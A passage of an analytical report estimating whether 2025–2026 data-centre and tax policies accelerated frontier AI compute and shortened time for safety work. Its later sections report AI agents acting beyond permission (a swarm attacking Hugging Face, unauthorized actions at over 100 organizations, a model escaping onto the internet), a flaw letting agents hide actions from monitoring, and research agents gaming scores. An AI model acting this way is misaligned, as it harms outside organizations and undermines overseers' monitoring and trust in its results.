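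The UAE's AI minister put the cost of Stargate UAE at more than $30 billion in January 2026, up from around $20 billion the previous spring. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, links this figure to the full 5 gigawatts. The figure can't cover all 5 gigawatts if it includes chips, since Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt alone to cost about $38 billion.

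Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, also sells mostly to foreigners. Its chief executive said only about 1% of its customers were inside the country, according to Particle.news' *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*. Semafor reports that Humain expected to open a 100-megawatt data center in 2026. Humain also has an agreement to build xAI a site of at least 500 megawatts, but it is only a framework agreement, far from an operating data center, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*.

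The Gulf could also speed up frontier AI by paying for data centers in the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the 2025 deals between Washington and the Gulf opened a huge flow of capital to sites in both places. MGX's stake in Stargate is some evidence for this. But extra capital speeds up building only if a shortage of money is slowing it. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term.

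### India, South Korea and Japan

India offers foreign data-center operators with global customers a twenty-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, about as much as a one-year delay would cost a comparable site in the United States. The tax holiday may persuade companies to build in India, but it doesn't shorten the time they need to build. The American company Colt bought land in Mumbai and took six years to start running a 100-megawatt data center there.

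South Korea has the opposite problem from the UAE. More than half of its power upgrade projects have been delayed in recent years, and one major transmission line is eight years behind schedule.

South Korea and Japan may matter more to frontier AI as suppliers than as hosts of data centers. South Korea has advanced chip factories, and Japan makes some of the most sophisticated chipmaking equipment. Public support for those industries could increase the world's supply of chips, which a data-center subsidy can't do directly. However, new factories would come too late to affect 2026.

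### China has the power but not the chips

China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Building a data center there costs about $6 million per megawatt, excluding chips, compared with $10 million in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and American export controls limit the chips it can buy abroad.

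Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a small fraction of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and might reach 104,000 in late December. In a study published on November 6, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. A later figure for Colossus 2 is 1,475,000, and Horinger's August estimate is 5.5% of that.

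Horinger also gets much less computing from its electricity:

| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |

Huawei could make up for less efficient chips by using more power, if it had enough chips. Horinger is part of East Data West Computing, a state program that began in 2022 and places data centers in China's energy-rich west. According to Hanso (2025), the program's target was 300 exaflops of national computing capacity, for AI and other uses, by 2025. The program helps with land and power, which China already has.

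Spending on the chip industry addresses the real shortage, but slowly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

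Huawei's chips add to the world's supply of AI chips, because American companies weren't going to use them. But Huawei's chips add less to frontier training. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September. National totals are even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and 2.8 million from estimating how much computing Chinese users need. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that 20% of the chips are working at any time. The article's range of 10% to 30% would give anything from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. For comparison, Epoch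 AI puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million.

### Did rivalry with China raise spending?

Rivalry with China influenced governments. Trump's January 2025 order made American dominance in AI an explicit aim. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want US allies to build faster, partly to stay ahead of China.

The same motive is much harder to see in the hyperscalers' budgets. When they raised their spending plans, they mostly talked about customers and their own products. Their closest rivals in spending were also each other. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion of capital spending in 2026 by five American companies and $102 billion by four Chinese ones.

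Chinese models may have had some influence. DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched the best American models in early 2025, which could have persuaded American developers that they needed more compute to stay ahead, or made investors doubt that expensive models would pay off. But the larger increases in Alphabet's and Meta's 2025 spending plans came months later, when cloud sales were growing quickly.

Rivalry may have helped American companies more through export controls than through any subsidy. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so by ChinaTalk's estimates the sale would roughly double China's computing capacity. It would also use factory capacity and memory that could have gone to chips for other buyers. Three million H100-equivalents is about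 twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Keeping even part of that supply away from China could therefore have given American companies more compute than all the foreign programs in the table did by the end of 2026.

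## Did compute and capabilities grow faster than the earlier trend?

None of the available data shows frontier AI speeding up after January 2025. The largest data centers have probably grown faster since 2024 than leading AI supercomputers did before, and the best models have improved faster, but both changes began before the policies. Total computing capacity is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. But the data are too rough to rule out an effect as small as the tax law's.

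Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, so a mistake in how it counts chips could affect several of the trends at once.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months.

There is little public data for recent models. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, released that July, still has the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth of four to six times a year would give about 4 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

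Companies were close to having enough chips in one place for such a run. If all of Colossus 2, at its November 2026 size, ran for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, it would perform 5.1 × 10^27 operations, though the run wouldn't finish until 2027. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that its data after early 2025 is limited for closed models, whose developers keep the details private. Grok 4 therefore probably held the record for so long more because of secrecy than because scaling stopped, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether training compute grew faster or slower than 5 times a year in 2026.

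Growth in training compute could well slow for reasons unrelated to policy. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Run length has grown by 26% to 50% a year, but many runs now last over 100 days, and Epoch AI expects growth of only 10% to 20% a year through 2030 because companies don't want to wait so long in a fast-moving field. If training compute grew fivefold a year, more and better chips must have contributed a factor of 3.3 to 4.0. With the slower growth in run length, compute would grow by a factor of 3.7 to 4.8 a year. Companies could make up the difference by building bigger clusters sooner, and the largest sites would then grow faster without any help from the government.

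### More chips without a bigger training run

A company that gets more chips doesn't have to train a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute for pretraining than GPT-4.5 did, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Each earlier GPT release had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

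On paper, OpenAI had enough chips for that. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which could have performed about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. OpenAI couldn't have used every chip for one run, because it also had users to serve and its chips were not all in one place. It also had a reason not to try. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

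Companies also need chips for experiments and inference. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third of AI power demand. Experiments help companies find better training methods before they pay for a big run, so extra chips can speed up frontier AI even if the largest run stays the same size. A larger run also doesn't always produce a much better model. Grok 4 trained on more data than any other model at the time, but Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

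### The largest single site

A site's computing capacity is easier to estimate than a training run, because satellites can see the buildings and cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds that the record for one data center has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI supercomputers doubled every 9 months from 2019 to early 2025. Doubling times convert to yearly growth as follows:

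growth per year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

| | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Computing, largest site since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Power, leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 12 months | 2.0 times |
| Power, largest site since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3 times |

The two datasets behind this apparent acceleration measure different things. Pilz and colleagues fitted their trend to 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, including government machines. Their rate for company-owned systems alone, 2.7 times a year, is the fairer comparison with today's commercial sites. Epoch AI follows only the record holder and has ten observations. It counts all the chips in a data center, even if the company doesn't use them as one cluster. It also uses the chips'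 8-bit speed, while Pilz and colleagues used the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, so the two trend lines can't simply be joined.

The steepness of the trend also depends on its starting date. Epoch AI starts with xAI's first Colossus, when the investment boom began to deliver finished data centers, and trends that start at the beginning of a boom tend to be steep.

Epoch AI tested how much errors in its data could matter by randomly changing the sites' sizes and dates 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results showed growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, a range that includes both older rates. So the largest sites probably started growing faster, but this is far from certain.

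Any acceleration in compute or capabilities came too early for the policies to have caused it. The record for computing power at a single site rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, a rate of 5.8 times a year. It then reached 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 in late November 2026, a rate of 3.1 times a year. The first rate covers only six months, so the apparent slowdown may not be meaningful, but there is no sign of an acceleration. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to sites open by May 2026, gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents when extended to late November, so Colossus 2 was almost exactly on trend.

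Growth in computing rose from 2.5 to 3.3 times a year. About half of that increase comes from faster growth in power and half from faster gains in how much computing chips do per watt. Growth in power rose from 2.0 to 2.3 times a year, a 15% increase. Growth in computing per watt, found by dividing computing growth by power growth, rose by about the same proportion. Policies on land, permits and electricity could explain at most the half that comes from power.

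Any sites that companies started because of the 2025 policies should mostly come online from 2027. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. It projects that the largest site in October 2027 will have 2 million H100-equivalents, half the size implied by the trend. Epoch expects growth to return to trend around the start of 2028, when two much larger sites are due.

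### Total computing capacity

The total depends on how many chips companies make and install, so it is less affected by one unusually large site. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, since the company had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

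Growth in the total stock of chips has also slowed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock was growing 3.3 times a year from 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported growth of 2.6 times over a year. This slowdown was to be expected, because after sales surged in 2023, each quarter's new chips were large in number compared with the existing stock. As the stock grows relative to new sales, its growth rate falls toward theirs.

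Recent growth looks fast, however, when compared with a longer period. Epoch AI found that the stock of Nvidia computing power had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. But the big jump came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two years before the policies.

Growth since then fits the increases in private spending and chip performance quite well. Hyperscalers have raised their capex by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which is also the factor by which new capacity has grown each year. The match is partly luck, because capex also pays for buildings, and other companies buy chips too.

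Total capacity could hide a change at the frontier companies, which use less than half of it. OpenAI is the only one whose growth is well documented:

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,700,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2024, before the policies, and again in 2025. Epoch AI expected a similar increase in 2026. OpenAI grew faster than the industry as a whole, but it was already doing so in 2024.

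### Capabilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

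A separate Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the best score rose about 90% faster afterward than before. April 2024 was seven months before Trump's election and nine months before he took office, so companies can't have been reacting to his policies.

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration, even though the fitted trend line bends in April and the first reasoning models came out in September. The exact date of the bend is uncertain because only a few models set a new record each year. A sudden improvement in September followed by faster growth could also make the fitted line bend too early. Other models improved slowly, which supports reasoning models as the cause, though companies may have put less effort into the others once reasoning models worked.

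The 2023 chip boom probably helped too. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Companies needed time to install those chips and train models on them, so many of the resulting models would have come out in 2024.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months. This faster growth also began before the policies, though METR chose 2024 as a starting point, so its figures don't establish exactly when. The measure can't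 show what happened later in 2026, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring.

### Would a change in 2025 have proved anything?

| Measure | Earlier growth | Recent growth | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times a year | Unknown | Unknown |
| Largest site, computing | 2.5 times a year | 3.3 times a year | By August 2024, if at all |
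| New chips sold | 6 times a year in 2023 | 2.5 times a year | 2024 |
| ECI | About 8 points a year | 14 points a year | April to September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | Around 2024 |

Even if growth had sped up just after January 2025, the reason might have been Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which spread at about the same time, rather than the policies. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar bought was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell came to account for most new spending. That doubling alone could have produced a visible jump in 2025.

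Demand also rose quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. AI may now be speeding up its own development. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. If models improve faster in late 2026, it will be hard to separate AI's contribution from any delayed effect of policy.

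Comparing countries would be a better test, since US policy should help American sites most. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Pilz and colleagues put the US share at about 75% in early 2025. These estimates show no sign that the share rose, but they are weak evidence because they use different data and Epoch AI's includes three years from before the policies.

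### Could policy have kept growth from slowing?

Growth might have slowed without government help, so steady growth doesn't show that the policies did nothing. Each step needs far more power, money and equipment than the last. The largest site gained almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents between February 2025 and November 2026, and it would have to gain over 9 million in the next 21 months to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

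This is the best argument for a policy effect that isn't visible in the trends, but it works only if some policy removed an obstacle in time. Most of the federal measures came too late, so the tax law is the main candidate.

On the higher of the earlier estimates, the law raised equipment purchases by 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. If all chip buyers responded that strongly and new capacity grew 2.5-fold each year, it would have grown about 2.3-fold in 2025 and 2.4-fold in 2026 without the law. On the low estimate, growth without the law would have been just under 2.5-fold in 2025. In both cases most of the effect comes in the first year, so the law would have given companies more chips without making capacity grow much faster afterward. Tariffs may have canceled much of the gain.

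### How large an effect would be visible?

An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a single record site's capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure 80% of the time, and its estimate of the opening date to be within three months. A permit that let the site open six weeks early would have an effect smaller than that error. Policy would have had to raise the largest site's yearly growth factor by more than half to push it above the uncertainty range of 2.3 to 5.1. At that rate, the largest site would have been about 2.4 times as big after two years as it would have been without the policy.

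An effect of policy would be easier to detect in total capacity, but still hard. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000, or about 15% either way, even though these chips are among the best-documented products. Some of that error should cancel out when comparing one quarter with another, but the choice of baseline adds more. One Epoch AI estimate has new capacity growing 2.5 times a year since 2024, while another gives 2.7 times for 2025. After two years, new capacity would be 17% higher at the second rate than at the first. To be detectable, policy would probably have had to raise new capacity by at least a fifth, which is more than even the high estimate for the tax law.

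Capability scores are even less sensitive. At the historical growth rate, training compute grows 10% in about three weeks. Even if growth in training compute caused the ECI's entire rise, an extra 10% would add 0.8 points, less than half the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

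## Did faster scaling leave less time for safety work?

By the end of 2026, pro-growth policy had probably shortened the time available for safety work by between a few days and a month, though tariffs may have offset some of that loss. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their own training by similar or longer periods that year. Official resistance to a coordinated slowdown could reduce the time for safety work by far more, but mostly after 2026.

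The time left for safety work depends partly on when models reach a given dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. The amount of useful safety work done before then also matters. Suppose a company has 500 safety researchers (an invented number) and models reach that capability 0.8 months sooner. The company loses 400 person-months of safety work. If it moved another 100 people to safety, it would make up the loss in four months.

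### From extra compute to months

If the compute used for the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, a run with k times the usual compute matches what the trend would have reached t years later, where g^t = k. Taking logarithms and converting to months gives:

months gained = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

A growth factor of 4.5 is within Epoch AI's range of four to six times a year.

| Extra training compute | Months gained at 4.5 times a year | Months gained if algorithms also improve 3.5 times a year |
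|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 3.0 |

In the earlier example, where capacity only doubled each year, the same 10% lead equaled about seven weeks of growth. The faster compute grows, the less time a given percentage lead represents.

The July 2025 tax law increased the amount of equipment in 2026 by 1.3% to 13%, according to the earlier estimates. If the largest training runs grew in proportion, the law made them happen between three days and a month sooner, and the lower half of that range is more likely. Tariffs that reduced building by 1.5% to 3% would have delayed them by four to seven days.

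A gain of 0.8 months makes only a small difference to what a model can do. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 14% in 0.8 months, so a model that could handle 16-hour tasks would handle 18-hour ones.

### What the formula leaves out

Better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress is equivalent to about a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, this makes "effective compute" grow almost 16-fold a year. At that rate, a policy that only makes training runs 10% larger speeds up development by just 0.4 months, as shown in the table's last column.

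But extra chips for experiments also lead to better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If a company has k times as many chips for both training and experiments, and keeps that lead, its effective compute ends up k^(1+r) times as large. The yearly growth factor of effective compute also becomes g^(1+r). The exponents cancel when the lead is converted into time, so 10% more chips again gains 0.8 months.

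The model also implies that if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. To check one part of this, the researchers compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as a power law. They don't consider this decisive, partly because the comparison covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off somewhat at the highest compute levels.

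In their forecast, if OpenAI's compute growth starts to slow around 2028, as the company's own spending projections imply, models that succeed half the time at month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. So if the December 2026 permitting law kept compute growing quickly at the end of the decade, it could reduce the time available for safety research by far more than everything else the government did in 2025 and 2026.

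Extra chips that go to serving users don't bring the next model forward at all, except through the revenue they earn.

AI that does AI research could make a small lead larger, and Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave this out. A company with more chips could run more automated researchers, whose discoveries would make the next ones more productive. But faster progress doesn't necessarily lengthen a lead measured in months. If the speed of progress depends only on how good the models already are, a company with a one-month head start reaches every later level of ability one month earlier, even if the gap in ability on any given date becomes enormous. The lead in months grows only if the extra chips keep speeding up the research.

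### Why even a month might matter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter. The signers worry that AI research will become automated and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. They don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

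In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment, meaning getting models to behave as intended. His main example is the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

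If he's right, one lost month is 8% to 17% of the time left, which is the best reason to care about small shifts. But his forecast is a personal judgment, and he has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies' position. However, his main rival, OpenAI's Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to slow down.

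Besides the METR tasks that models had outgrown, there is other evidence that testing and oversight had fallen behind. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

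Companies sometimes released models before evaluation was complete. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities.

An extra month would not necessarily have fixed the problem. OpenAI could have looked for many of these flaws earlier, and it found several quickly once it stopped training to look. Inattention may have contributed as much as lack of time.

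### When AI does the safety research

Any months lost to faster scaling matter less if stronger models can do safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery, and helping with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose Claude models did the research.

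For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

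A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by improving on just one. The program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions. A monitor blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

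On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On the seven problems they worked on, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, which is less than the $1,200 one person would earn for eight hours at the study's rate.

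In an experiment closer to frontier development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had optimized for that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave in real use.

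These results are encouraging, but only for problems that already have good tests. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes experiments slow, while capabilities research gets easier feedback. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. The researchers caught these cases afterwards and didn't report any of the methods, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might not have been caught.

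*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. Automated researchers could make mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A company would then wrongly believe its next model was safe. If the paper is right, faster AI progress would produce much more safety research without making its conclusions more trustworthy.

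Automation changes little either way if policy shifts AI development by a few weeks, because policy that brings capable models forward by two weeks also brings automated safety researchers forward by about as much.

### Earlier models and later jumps

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly.

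Some safety research needs more capable models, which could be an argument for faster scaling. Suppose models useful for safety research would arrive in January 2026 and dangerous ones in January 2028. If policy brings both forward by a month, researchers still have two years between them. They lose time only if policy raises the growth rate, or if it takes effect after the useful models have arrived. The July 2025 tax law affected later models more than earlier ones, so safety researchers probably lost at least part of whatever time it took off the wait for dangerous models. Legislators lost time too, because having better models to study doesn't let them pass laws faster.

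Another objection to delay, which applies mainly to pauses in training, is that it may lead to a faster jump later. If companies stopped large training runs for six months but kept installing chips, they could then go straight to a run about twice as large, with no models in between for researchers to study, and soon catch up to where they would have been without the pause. But when a data center opens late for lack of a permit or power, fewer chips are ready for a sudden jump, so the objection is a weak defense of policies that speed up construction.

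### The pauses of 2026

Running the earlier formula backwards shows how much extra compute it would take to cancel a delay.

| Company | What stopped | Length | Compute needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | 6% |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | 5% |
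| Anthropic, November to January | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least 6 weeks | 19% |

OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that two-week pause, and that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the second pause, which began after a model escaped onto the internet. During that pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their test environments and fixed the flaws they found.

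Anthropic said it delayed training its next model as a precaution, not in response to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. This makes the six-week delay more useful than an equally long wait for an electrical transformer, because it adds safety work as well as time. IANS reports in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

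OpenAI's two pauses nominally total 25 days, which would cancel the effect of about 11% more compute. That is close to the high estimate for the tax law. Anthropic's six-week delay is longer than any estimated policy effect.

The effect on the frontier was probably smaller. Both companies kept doing other research, and some of it will improve later models. A pause at one company also doesn't slow its rivals, and Mathur notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's delay will mostly affect models released in 2027.

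OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in September. Shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow frontier development, since a company can still study the model and use it to develop the next one.

Safety measures can also use compute. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitors. A company with more chips can spare this compute more easily, so part of any policy-driven increase in compute may have gone to safety.

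Critics think the companies have offered far too little. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only twelve weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which would total roughly 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the extra year or two he asked for, though the waits would delay development by less than their full length because researchers could keep working with older models.

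### Did official resistance cost more time?

A coordinated slowdown could gain far more time for safety work than stopping every pro-growth policy. Governments limiting compute alone would have to cut the largest training run on a given date by a factor of 4.5 to gain one year, and by a factor of about 20 to gain two. No estimate of the effect of data-center policy is close to that large.

Companies say they need help from governments to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. But the blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and quotes Trump as insisting that "whoever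 wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times also criticized the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

This resistance probably took little time away from safety work before the end of 2026. The employees' letter came out only in late July, and its signers said the tools for slowing the whole frontier didn't exist yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors a legal limit on risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, with outside experts to assess it, but admits that this would take longer to prepare than simpler rules. Even if the government had agreed with the letter the day it appeared, it could hardly have had such a system working by December.

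Refusing to support a slowdown could easily lose more time for safety work later on than data-center policy does. If official support would have given a 12-month slowdown a 10% chance of happening, refusing it loses 1.2 months on average, slightly more than the high estimate for the tax law. That 10% is only an illustration, and the true chance depends heavily on China. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so the United States could lose its whole lead if it alone slowed down for a year or two. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls in place while negotiating with China. He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

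The US government supported some limits on AI. It restricted the Anthropic and OpenAI models that worried officials in 2026, and it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House also persuaded leading companies to sign a voluntary accord. According to Amodei, the accord recommends steps similar to his plan to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far given those evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
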